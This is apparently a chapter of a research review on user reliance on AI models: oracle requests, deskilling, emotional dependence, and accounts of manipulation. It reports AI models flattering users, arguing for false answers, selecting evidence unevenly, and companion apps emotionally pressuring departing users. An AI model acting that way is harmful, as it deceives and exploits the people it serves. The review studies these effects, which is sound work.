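Sharma and colleagues judged whole conversations. Myra Cheng, who also led the experiments on praise and blame in personal conflicts, has studied users' requests with another team (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). *LLMs as Oracles* distinguishes requests that ask an assistant to settle a subjective personal question from requests for help in settling it oneself. It calls the first kind "oracle" requests, after the ancient practice of taking such questions to Delphi.

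Their typology covers four tasks, two about what the user believes and two about what the user does. The bookkeeper could phrase each task either way.

| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Does my manager want me gone? | Why else might a manager cancel meetings? |
| Judging right and wrong | Is it selfish of me to quit now? | What might my colleagues and my family think about it? |
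| Choosing what to do | Should I resign on Friday? | What are my options besides resigning? |
| Expressing oneself | Write a message telling my brother I've quit. | Make my message to my brother warmer. |

A Gemini model sorted users' messages into these eight categories or a ninth for everything else, such as coding and factual questions. It agreed with each of two human experts on a little over 70% of a test sample. Merely describing a problem did not count as an oracle request, even if the user hoped for advice.

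In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of questions about beliefs were oracle requests, while requests about actions were split roughly evenly. The collections were WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that Bisbee and colleagues also used, and ThoughtTrace, a smaller set from 2026. In ThoughtTrace, men and people aged 34 or under made oracle requests more often than others.

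The 90% figure reflects ordinary speech as much as faith in AI. People ask "Was I being unreasonable?" far more naturally than "What perspectives might people have on my behaviour?", and they ask their friends the same thing without regarding them as all-knowing. In an experiment in the same paper, 520 people discussed a decision with a language model, and about half were told that they were talking to another person. Even in that group, 11% of messages were oracle requests, compared with 20% among those who knew that their partner was an AI. The models had different instructions in the two groups, so their behaviour may explain part of the gap.

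### The trend from 2023 to 2026

In WildChat, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly between April 2023 and May 2024, but users increasingly asked ChatGPT to interpret situations and pass judgement, and less often asked it to map out options. The record ends in the month GPT-4o appeared, so it does not cover the period when users in Karnam and colleagues' study began to follow many more suggestions.

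Cheng and colleagues built a tool that analysed people's ChatGPT or Claude histories without sending the researchers the text. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used an assistant for personal matters, and 52 completed the study. Those 52 contributed 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, about 30,600 of which concerned subjective personal questions.

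Among these personal questions, the odds that a donor's message was an oracle request rose by 40% a year. A donor whose share of oracle requests started at 50% would reach 58% a year later. This estimate compares each donor's earlier and later messages, so the rise is not just due to new kinds of users joining. Requests to interpret a situation grew faster than requests to make a decision, while requests for a range of options declined.

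But oracle requests did not become a significantly larger share of the donors' messages. The total number of messages roughly doubled each year, and oracle requests grew only slightly faster, by a factor of about 2.3. This was partly because the donors asked the assistant to write personal messages for them less often. Without these writing tasks, the share of oracle requests among all messages did rise.

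Gemini labelled too many messages as requests for interpretation. One human expert agreed with this label 30% of the time and the other 47%. Many of the disputed messages were requests for a judgement, which also count as oracle requests, and each expert confirmed 78% of the messages Gemini labelled as oracle requests. The overall trend in oracle requests is therefore more reliable than the trend in requests for interpretation.

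Both the users and the models changed during these years, and the records cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects how people make requests. They analysed messages from an earlier experiment in which 1,015 people talked to an assistant for three weeks. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic version and 5.5% of messages to one that challenged users, compared with 4.4% for a balanced version. The difference was small and did not grow over the three weeks.

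### How donors reacted to their own records

Before uploading their histories, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 correctly named the most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking the assistant to make a decision third, but it was the most common use in their records. They ranked gathering information to make their own judgement second, but it came second to last in the records.

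The tool then showed them charts of their use, with examples from their own messages. Nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote that they felt "a little gross" about asking AI what to do more often than asking it for help. Another said they let AI decide mainly when they were under stress, and otherwise preferred to work things out themselves.

When asked to name one change they would make, 19 of the 52 said they would rely less on AI to tell them what to think or do. Seven wanted to use AI more, and six planned no change. Separately, 25 said they were using AI about as much as they wanted, and 23 said they were using it more than they wanted. For personal questions, 22 leaned toward having an assistant help them reach their own conclusions, six leaned toward having it tell them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

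These answers suggest that some people's habits differ from what they would choose on reflection, which is a better reason for concern than the habits alone. But the wording of the charts may have influenced the answers, because it contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself," and few adults like to think the first describes them. The researchers did avoid mentioning possible harms beforehand. They did not check whether the 19 donors later changed their behaviour.

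### What happens outside the chat

Suppose all three collections included the bookkeeper's conversation, and it ended with her accepting a draft of her resignation letter. Karnam and colleagues would count her as having followed a suggestion. Cheng and colleagues would probably record an oracle request when she asked whether her plan was crazy, and Sharma and colleagues might see potential for a distorted action. None of them would know whether she sent the letter. If she said in a new chat that she regretted sending it, Sharma and colleagues would not connect the two chats, because they examined each conversation separately.

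In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who made at least one oracle request changed their leaning more during the conversation than people who made none. They may have followed the answers, or undecided people may be both more likely to ask for a decision and easier to sway. People who thought they were talking to a human changed their leaning as much as those who knew it was an AI, although they made fewer oracle requests. Even this experiment measured only what people said they were inclined to do.

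A log also contains little evidence of what someone values. The transcript could be identical whether the bookkeeper has wanted to leave for years and lacks only the words, or is angry about one bad meeting. In the first case, a ready-made letter helps her do what she wants. In the second, it may commit her to something she would reject a week later. Cheng and colleagues therefore avoid judging which questions people should hand over, since one cannot tell from a prompt whether the answer served the user's goals or preserved their autonomy.

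A log also cannot show what would have happened without the assistant. The bookkeeper might have asked her sister, who also thinks the manager is a bully, or she might have resigned during an argument without writing anything. None of the three collections includes a control group of people who did not chat with an assistant.

Sharma and colleagues gave severe ratings for reliance to one group of users who asked Claude for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. These ratings are also limited because a single transcript doesn't show whether a user needs this help every day or is having an exceptionally bad week.

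## Studies of reliance and dependence over time

To distinguish a lasting habit from a temporary lapse, researchers follow people over time or take the assistant away and see how they do without it. These studies examine three separate problems: people may keep following an assistant that gives wrong advice, lose a skill or the willingness to try alone, or come to need the assistant emotionally. Each can occur without the others. For example, a student who lets a chatbot solve every fraction problem may never learn fractions, even if the answers are all correct and he has no emotional attachment to it.

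### Learning when to stop following advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

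The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had been right | Mixed record | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

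Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). Unsure students who got no feedback rated the assistant that had been wrong as making more errors than the other, but this did not stop them from following it.

Feedback helped, but 61% of unsure students still switched after seeing the assistant fail four times in a row, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When there are only two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the other answer. Few seem to have done this.

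Feedback also increased trust in the assistant that had been right. In the experiment with confident students, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. Among students who had seen its perfect record, 67% abandoned a correct answer after seeing the assistant's wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had not seen the record. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but because real assistants are right most of the time, their users may struggle to notice the occasional error.

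Knowing something about the subject gave students some protection against false arguments. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, 84% switched when the assistant argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, false arguments worked as well as true ones. People may therefore be worst at spotting bad advice when they are unsure, which is also when they most want advice.

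The assistant's arguments mattered too. Among confident students, 42% switched answers after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

These experiments were a harsher test than ordinary use because the assistant was allowed to invent facts. They were also easier in one way, because participants got quicker and clearer feedback than people usually get outside a laboratory. The bookkeeper may wait a year to find out how her new job turns out, and she will never learn what would have happened if she had stayed.

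Higher stakes may make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less likely to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. When money depended on their answers, they admitted ignorance more often and asked for advice much less.

### Practising with an assistant and then losing it

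*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without help than if one had never received help. This definition covers both beginners who miss out on practice and experts whose skills decline from disuse. Most experiments have studied missed practice.

In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without AI. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A tutor version of the assistant, which followed guidance from teachers, reduced the loss. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the smaller loss does not mean students learned more with the tutor than they would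 have without AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. One group could use GPT-5 for the first part of a task, while a control group worked alone. Both groups were then given three final problems to do without help, and could skip any of them.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
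|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the loss is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying answers, so more weak participants remained in the GPT-5 group. The second experiment instead used a test taken before anyone had access to AI. The gap in solved problems then shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

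The evidence that people solved fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solved problems. Unwillingness to try could therefore explain up to about half of that gap. Participants had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers. They took the final test immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

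In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Liu and colleagues caution that this does not prove hints are harmless. Their data support this caution, because people who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had used AI. They were probably more able or motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

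Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, found that in a university proof course, every 100 additional messages to a chatbot were associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. But students with less confidence in their own ability used the chatbot more, so heavy use may partly reflect difficulty with the course rather than cause it.

Not every experiment finds a loss. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an assistant improved people's play in a game scored by the number of discs they held. After the assistant was removed, they did not reliably do better than a control group that had never had it. They still rated their success in the unassisted round more highly than that group did, so they may not have noticed that the benefit had disappeared. However, those who had often explained their thinking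 to the assistant held more discs afterwards than the control group.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which ChatGPT and another assistant, Iris, raised students' scores on an exercise but made almost no difference to their scores on a supervised test of what they had learned. AI designed for teaching can do better. The paper on business tutoring cites a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues, in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Both kinds of tutor were told beforehand which mistakes a student had made, and neither saw the final test. The AI tutors planned lessons and set practice problems, so students still had to do the work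 themselves.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity during essay tasks and argued in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) that using an assistant builds up "cognitive debt." Liu and colleagues list this study among those limited by small samples. Even in a large sample, lower brain activity while someone uses an assistant could mean only that the task was easier. A test of how well people write without the assistant would be better evidence of a lost skill.

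Evidence that experts lose skills comes mainly from medicine. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The rate at which they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell by 21% after 12 weeks of AI-assisted work. The study was small and observational, so other changes in their work or patients may have contributed. The AI analysed images rather than holding conversations.

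### Emotional dependence over weeks

MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of emotional dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

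The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people who were already lonely or struggling may have talked for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether daily conversations helped or harmed people compared with having none.

The topic did affect whom people said they would turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) analysed another question from the same trial, which asked participants whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share choosing a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Most people still wanted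 to talk to a human, and the study recorded stated preferences, not whom people later turned to.

Shi and colleagues also found that a single five-minute conversation about an emotional experience could change whether people preferred to talk to an AI or a person. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to another participant. The human alternative was a stranger, however, so this is weak evidence about whether people would choose an AI over a friend.

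An assistant's warmth can also increase attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions expressed emotions, joked and showed interest in a relationship with the user. The study had 2,028 British adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

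On scales from 0 to 100, users of the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the colder ones, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet these users' enjoyment declined, and the friendlier versions' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on users' emotional health or social life. Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the most intense version put some people off.

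Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of developing dependency because they missed the assistant more over time while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret alone, because the classification depends on whether two ratings rose or fell, and random changes would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible combinations. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. This is a small increase, and only in an early sign of dependence, because a four-week study is too short to establish that anyone needs an assistant to cope.

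Trials with other comparison groups suggest that companion chatbots don't isolate most people within weeks, but don't replace human company either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the trial, adds that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a two-week experiment with 296 new university students, in which contact with another student reduced loneliness more than a chatbot did.

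A longer trial tested Flourish, an app designed to support students' mental health, over a semester. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that 58% of participants who described using the app mentioned better well-being, in line with the trial's measured results. A chatbot built to support mental health can evidently help, but the result doesn't apply to companion apps whose makers earn money from long conversations.

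Observational studies cover longer periods, but their results are hard to interpret. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes people who used chatbots more for social purposes after feeling isolated, and then felt more isolated four months later. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), continued use of Character.AI was associated with less human contact and lower well-being about a year later, but only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. A breakup, for example, may lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to see fewer people, and even careful statistical adjustments may miss such causes. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, by contrast, reports that talking to Replika, a companion app, can reduce loneliness.

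### Two weeks without AI

An assistant can also replace human contact for people who feel no attachment to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. They paid one group to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites.

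Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also met more people in person, while their working hours did not change significantly. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. But 42% of the written answers about social life described little or no change, and general emotional state did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 people answered that survey.

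In the main experiment, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which weakens the result. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers and got similar estimates. The groups also differed in pay, since people could earn $80 for two weeks but less than $6 for one day. Participants knew what they had given up, and no adjustment can rule out that they expected to feel better.

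Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the ban. The researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who need it most probably declined, so the result does not show that few people depend on AI.

### Keeping a departing user in the chat

Some products encourage attachment when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that many users of companion apps say goodbye before closing the app, especially when they are more engaged. According to the paper, companion apps exploit this moment to prolong the conversation, for example with messages that play on the user's emotions. The apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so longer conversations can earn them more. The researchers included the app Flourish for contrast because they expected it not to manipulate departing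 users.

AI companions can appeal to a user's sympathy well before the user says goodbye. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that often claimed to have needs, which made users feel responsible for them. One companion constantly asked a woman for reassurance that she loved him. Another brought up its own needs after a user complained of being tired of studying. Because the interviews were with people who had had such experiences, they cannot show how common those experiences are.

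The evidence on general assistants is less direct. ChatGPT often ends a reply by offering more help, which may prolong a chat, but an offer to draft a letter, for example, doesn't put emotional pressure on someone who wants to leave. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was closest to the moderately friendly version that produced the most attachment in their trial. The test did not examine how the models responded to a goodbye, so it is evidence that models have become warmer, but not that they try to keep people talking.

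### When handing over a task is reasonable

Using a tool can be reasonable even if people do the task worse without it. Few drivers regret being unable to cross an unfamiliar city from memory, and an accountant who divides slowly on paper can use a calculator. If the tool is nearly always available, a test without it measures an ability people may seldom need.

This argument works well for navigation and arithmetic, partly because calculators hardly ever make mistakes and drivers usually discover a wrong turn within minutes. An assistant's career advice is less reliable, and the user may wait months for feedback that is hard to interpret. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who received no feedback had trouble detecting bad advice even when the assistant was wrong every time.

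*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a three-year study in which people's spatial memory declined in proportion to their use of satellite navigation, and heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction. Many people would accept that loss for the convenience, but a doctor who must notice what the AI misses cannot accept a similar loss of skill, because patients depend on the doctor's ability to check its work.

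Learners have a different problem, since they may need one skill to acquire others. Liu and colleagues answer the comparison with calculators by pointing out that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. Experts have already done that learning and may keep more of it. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* gives the example of abacus experts, who can still calculate without an abacus by imagining one.

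Even experts need practice if they may have to work without the tool. The same paper estimated from 53 studies of unused skills that half of the eventual decline occurs within about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. These are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that someone who must be able to take over in an outage should practise more than once or twice a year.

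The argument for delegation is also weaker when people give up something they didn't mean to. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may not notice that she has stopped calling her mother to ask. The Claude users who sought guidance before almost every action had delegated even choices that take little skill or time to make. A faster or more accurate assistant would not make up for their being unable to decide alone.

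## How to tell help from undue influence

If the bookkeeper's AI assistant persuades her to stay in her job, it may have helped her or taken advantage of her. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart. The table shows how six of them apply to different versions of her conversation. Each test gives at least one answer that most people would reject.

| Influence is undue if… | But this would include | And it would leave out |
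|---|---|---|
| it changed her choice | Reminding her of a bonus due in four months, so that she waits for it | Flattering a bad plan she already had |
| she did not notice it | Putting the most useful option first in a list | Openly nagging her until she gives in |
| it served a hidden interest | Recommending the best course for her, which also pays a hidden commission | Talking her into a bad plan from which nobody gains |
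| it bypassed her reasoning | A moving story that makes her see what she would miss | Giving her only the true arguments for one side, which she weighs carefully |
| it left her worse off | Sound advice followed by bad luck | A lie that frightens her into a choice that turns out well |
| she would reject it on learning of it | Deliberate criticism that she needed but resents | Flattery that has won her over so completely that she approves of it |

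Some people would call the hidden commission undue even if the course suits her perfectly. A company might reply that its assistant has to recommend some course first, so it may as well be one that pays a commission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) gives a counterexample to a similar defence of nudges. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

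The same entry shows why outcomes cannot settle whether influence is undue. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is better off, and he has supported her own choice, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to do it. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it does not seem to be the only thing wrong with it.

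### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

Philosophers disagree most about whether undue influence has to be hidden and what it has to do to a person's reasoning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Putting the most useful option first would not meet this definition, as long as it does not rely on the user picking the first item without reading the rest.

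The definition fits the bookshop experiment well, because most readers in the ordinary persuasion group noticed no bias. It is harder to apply to the readers who saw a "Sponsored" label. They knew about the payment but probably didn't know how much it had shaped the descriptions, which would make the influence only partly hidden.

A stronger objection to the hidden-influence view is that much manipulation is obvious. People usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and the companion chatbot that constantly asked a woman for reassurance that she loved it did so openly. Defenders of the view reply that a person who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other fact. They say that if she can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she can but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it means that a chatbot could beg a user every night not to leave, and this would not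 count as manipulation.

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they work, but hardly anything that happens in a chat. If it covers every influence other than rational argument, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview.

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at how influence affects a person's thinking. In 1996 Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions should meet certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure, arguing that people who give in to it make a different mistake by acting against their own better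 judgment. On this "Mistake Account," the companion's pleas can be manipulative however obvious they are. A one-sided set of true arguments can also be manipulative, because it draws too much attention to one side.

The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a bank has secretly instructed the bookkeeper's assistant to bring up savings whenever users are upset, because that is when they are easiest to frighten. Her savings really are too small, and some fear is appropriate. Susser and colleagues' definition would count this as manipulation, since the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness. Noggle's account requires a mistake, and it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

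Each account has a practical drawback for researchers. They can test whether people noticed an influence, but that test misses open pressure. To identify mistakes, they need to know what the person should have believed or paid attention to. That is easy enough for a tax calculation, but someone would have to judge how much attention the bookkeeper's commute deserves.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on features such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects the person does not want, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. This view does not settle borderline cases, but it suggests that researchers should measure and report each feature separately instead of declaring that an assistant does or does not manipulate.

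### Influence that nobody intended

Assistants raise a further problem, because many accounts of manipulation require an intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) includes Noggle's theory among these, since it defines manipulation by what the influencer intentionally does to someone's attitudes. But nobody is known to have told Claude Fable 5 to select research papers unevenly for an engineer with an offer from Anthropic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever holds users' attention longest. The algorithm may settle on a version that people would call manipulative if a designer had deliberately chosen it.

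If manipulation requires intention, a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, whatever it does to them. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way to avoid this conclusion. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), he argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. In a later version of his view, manipulators do not care whether their methods show people any reasons to do what the manipulators want. A developer that rewards popular replies without checking whether they give users good reasons would fit this description, even if it never meant to flatter anyone.

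Outsiders with access to a developer's records can examine what it tested and ignored, whereas nobody can settle what an assistant intends. However, a careful developer can still release an assistant that misleads people. Evidence of carelessness helps to decide who is to blame, but only measuring the assistant's effects can show whether users need protection.

### Compared with what?

Whether an assistant appears to help or harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that 100 people share the bookkeeper's plan to resign without enough savings. Forty go ahead if they decide alone, 30 if they consult an ordinary assistant, and 20 if they consult one that flatters less. The ordinary assistant then prevents ten bad decisions compared with no advice, and causes ten compared with the better assistant. Both statements are true, so a company could cite the first and a critic the second.

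A control group that doesn't chat shows whether consulting the assistant leaves people better off, but not why. People who discuss a problem with an assistant also spend more time thinking about it, which may itself help. Some researchers therefore have the control group chat about something unrelated, which accounts for the experience of using a chatbot but not for the extra time spent on the problem.

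Comparing a slanted assistant with a neutral one isolates the effect of the slant, but researchers have to decide what counts as neutral. In Fisher and colleagues' political experiment, even the neutral assistant moved supporters of both parties in the liberal direction on some topics. Using that assistant as the baseline hides its own influence. Cheng and colleagues' baseline had the opposite problem, because it condemned users whatever they had done.

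A search engine is a more realistic alternative, because many people would otherwise use one, though search results are not neutral either. *DeliberationBench* cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. But two groups can learn the same amount and still make different choices, especially if only one receives a recommendation.

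The result of comparing an assistant with a human adviser depends heavily on which human is chosen. The bookkeeper's sister, who also dislikes the manager, sets a much lower standard than an experienced careers adviser with nothing to sell, so an assistant that flatters less than the sister may still flatter too much. The comparison is useful for judging what happens when people replace one adviser with the other, but it cannot show that either is good enough.

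### A deliberative poll as the standard

*DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, proposes that an assistant should move people's opinions roughly as a deliberative poll would. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts with competing views, then answer the survey again. People who disagree about fossil fuels could still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change minds on the subject.

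The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which had been told to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics, for about ten minutes on average, and the others discussed travel.

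Among those who discussed policy, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political questions and 1.30 on those about chatbots, although some of that shift is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats, and the link was unlikely to be due to chance for either set of questions. There was no clear link among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak link would have been harder to detect.

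In the polls on general political questions, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chats it was practically unchanged. Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, while in the polls they had become less spread out. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test this. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so it does not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary assistant brought people's choices closer together.

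The standard itself faces several objections. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and that choice is never entirely neutral. The idea comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration, among other issues. People in a second random sample might have changed their minds differently, so a model could match one poll but not the next. An assistant would also score worse for correcting an error in the briefing materials.

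The most serious objection is that the benchmark compares only results. In an article for the Cosmos Institute, the researchers acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, so they do not want developers to train models to match the polls. Instead, they want developers to investigate models that move people in unrelated or opposite directions, and to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance. That seems the right way to use it. A good score gives some reassurance about public questions, but the benchmark does not cover private decisions, such as whether the bookkeeper should resign, which citizens' panels have not discussed.

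### Separating good reliance from bad

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether people followed the assistant when they should have, without needing a panel. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures. Each person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again.

Suppose that 40 people start with a wrong answer and receive right advice, and that 30 of them switch. Another 20 start with the right answer and receive wrong advice, and 12 of them hold firm. Relative AI reliance is the share of the first group who switch:

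$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{started wrong and received right advice}} = \frac{30}{40} = 75\%$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of the second group who hold firm:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept a right answer despite wrong advice}}{\text{started right and received wrong advice}} = \frac{12}{20} = 60\%$$

The number of correct answers rises from 20 to 42 because the AI corrected 30 people and misled eight. Reporting only the net gain of 22 would hide the eight people it misled.

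Cruder measures leave out even more. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also lists the switch fraction, the share of people who adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Here it is 38 out of 60, or 63%. It would also be 63% if all 20 people who started right had switched and only 18 of the 40 who started wrong had, but the number of correct answers would then have fallen by two.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. An older approach includes them, so adding another 100 people who started with the right answer, received correct advice and kept their answer would raise the share showing "appropriate" reliance from 70% to 89%, although nobody had become better at judging advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies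 and found that ten used each approach. Results from the two groups are therefore hard to compare.

Excluding cases where the person and the assistant already agree can miss harm from a sycophantic assistant. Suppose someone tells the assistant their wrong answer and it agrees. The case counts toward neither measure, even if the person was about to reconsider. The remaining two studies in the review used a third approach, which counts such cases as "detrimental reliance." Researchers who study assistants that know the user's opinion need either a measure of this kind or a comparison group that decides without advice.

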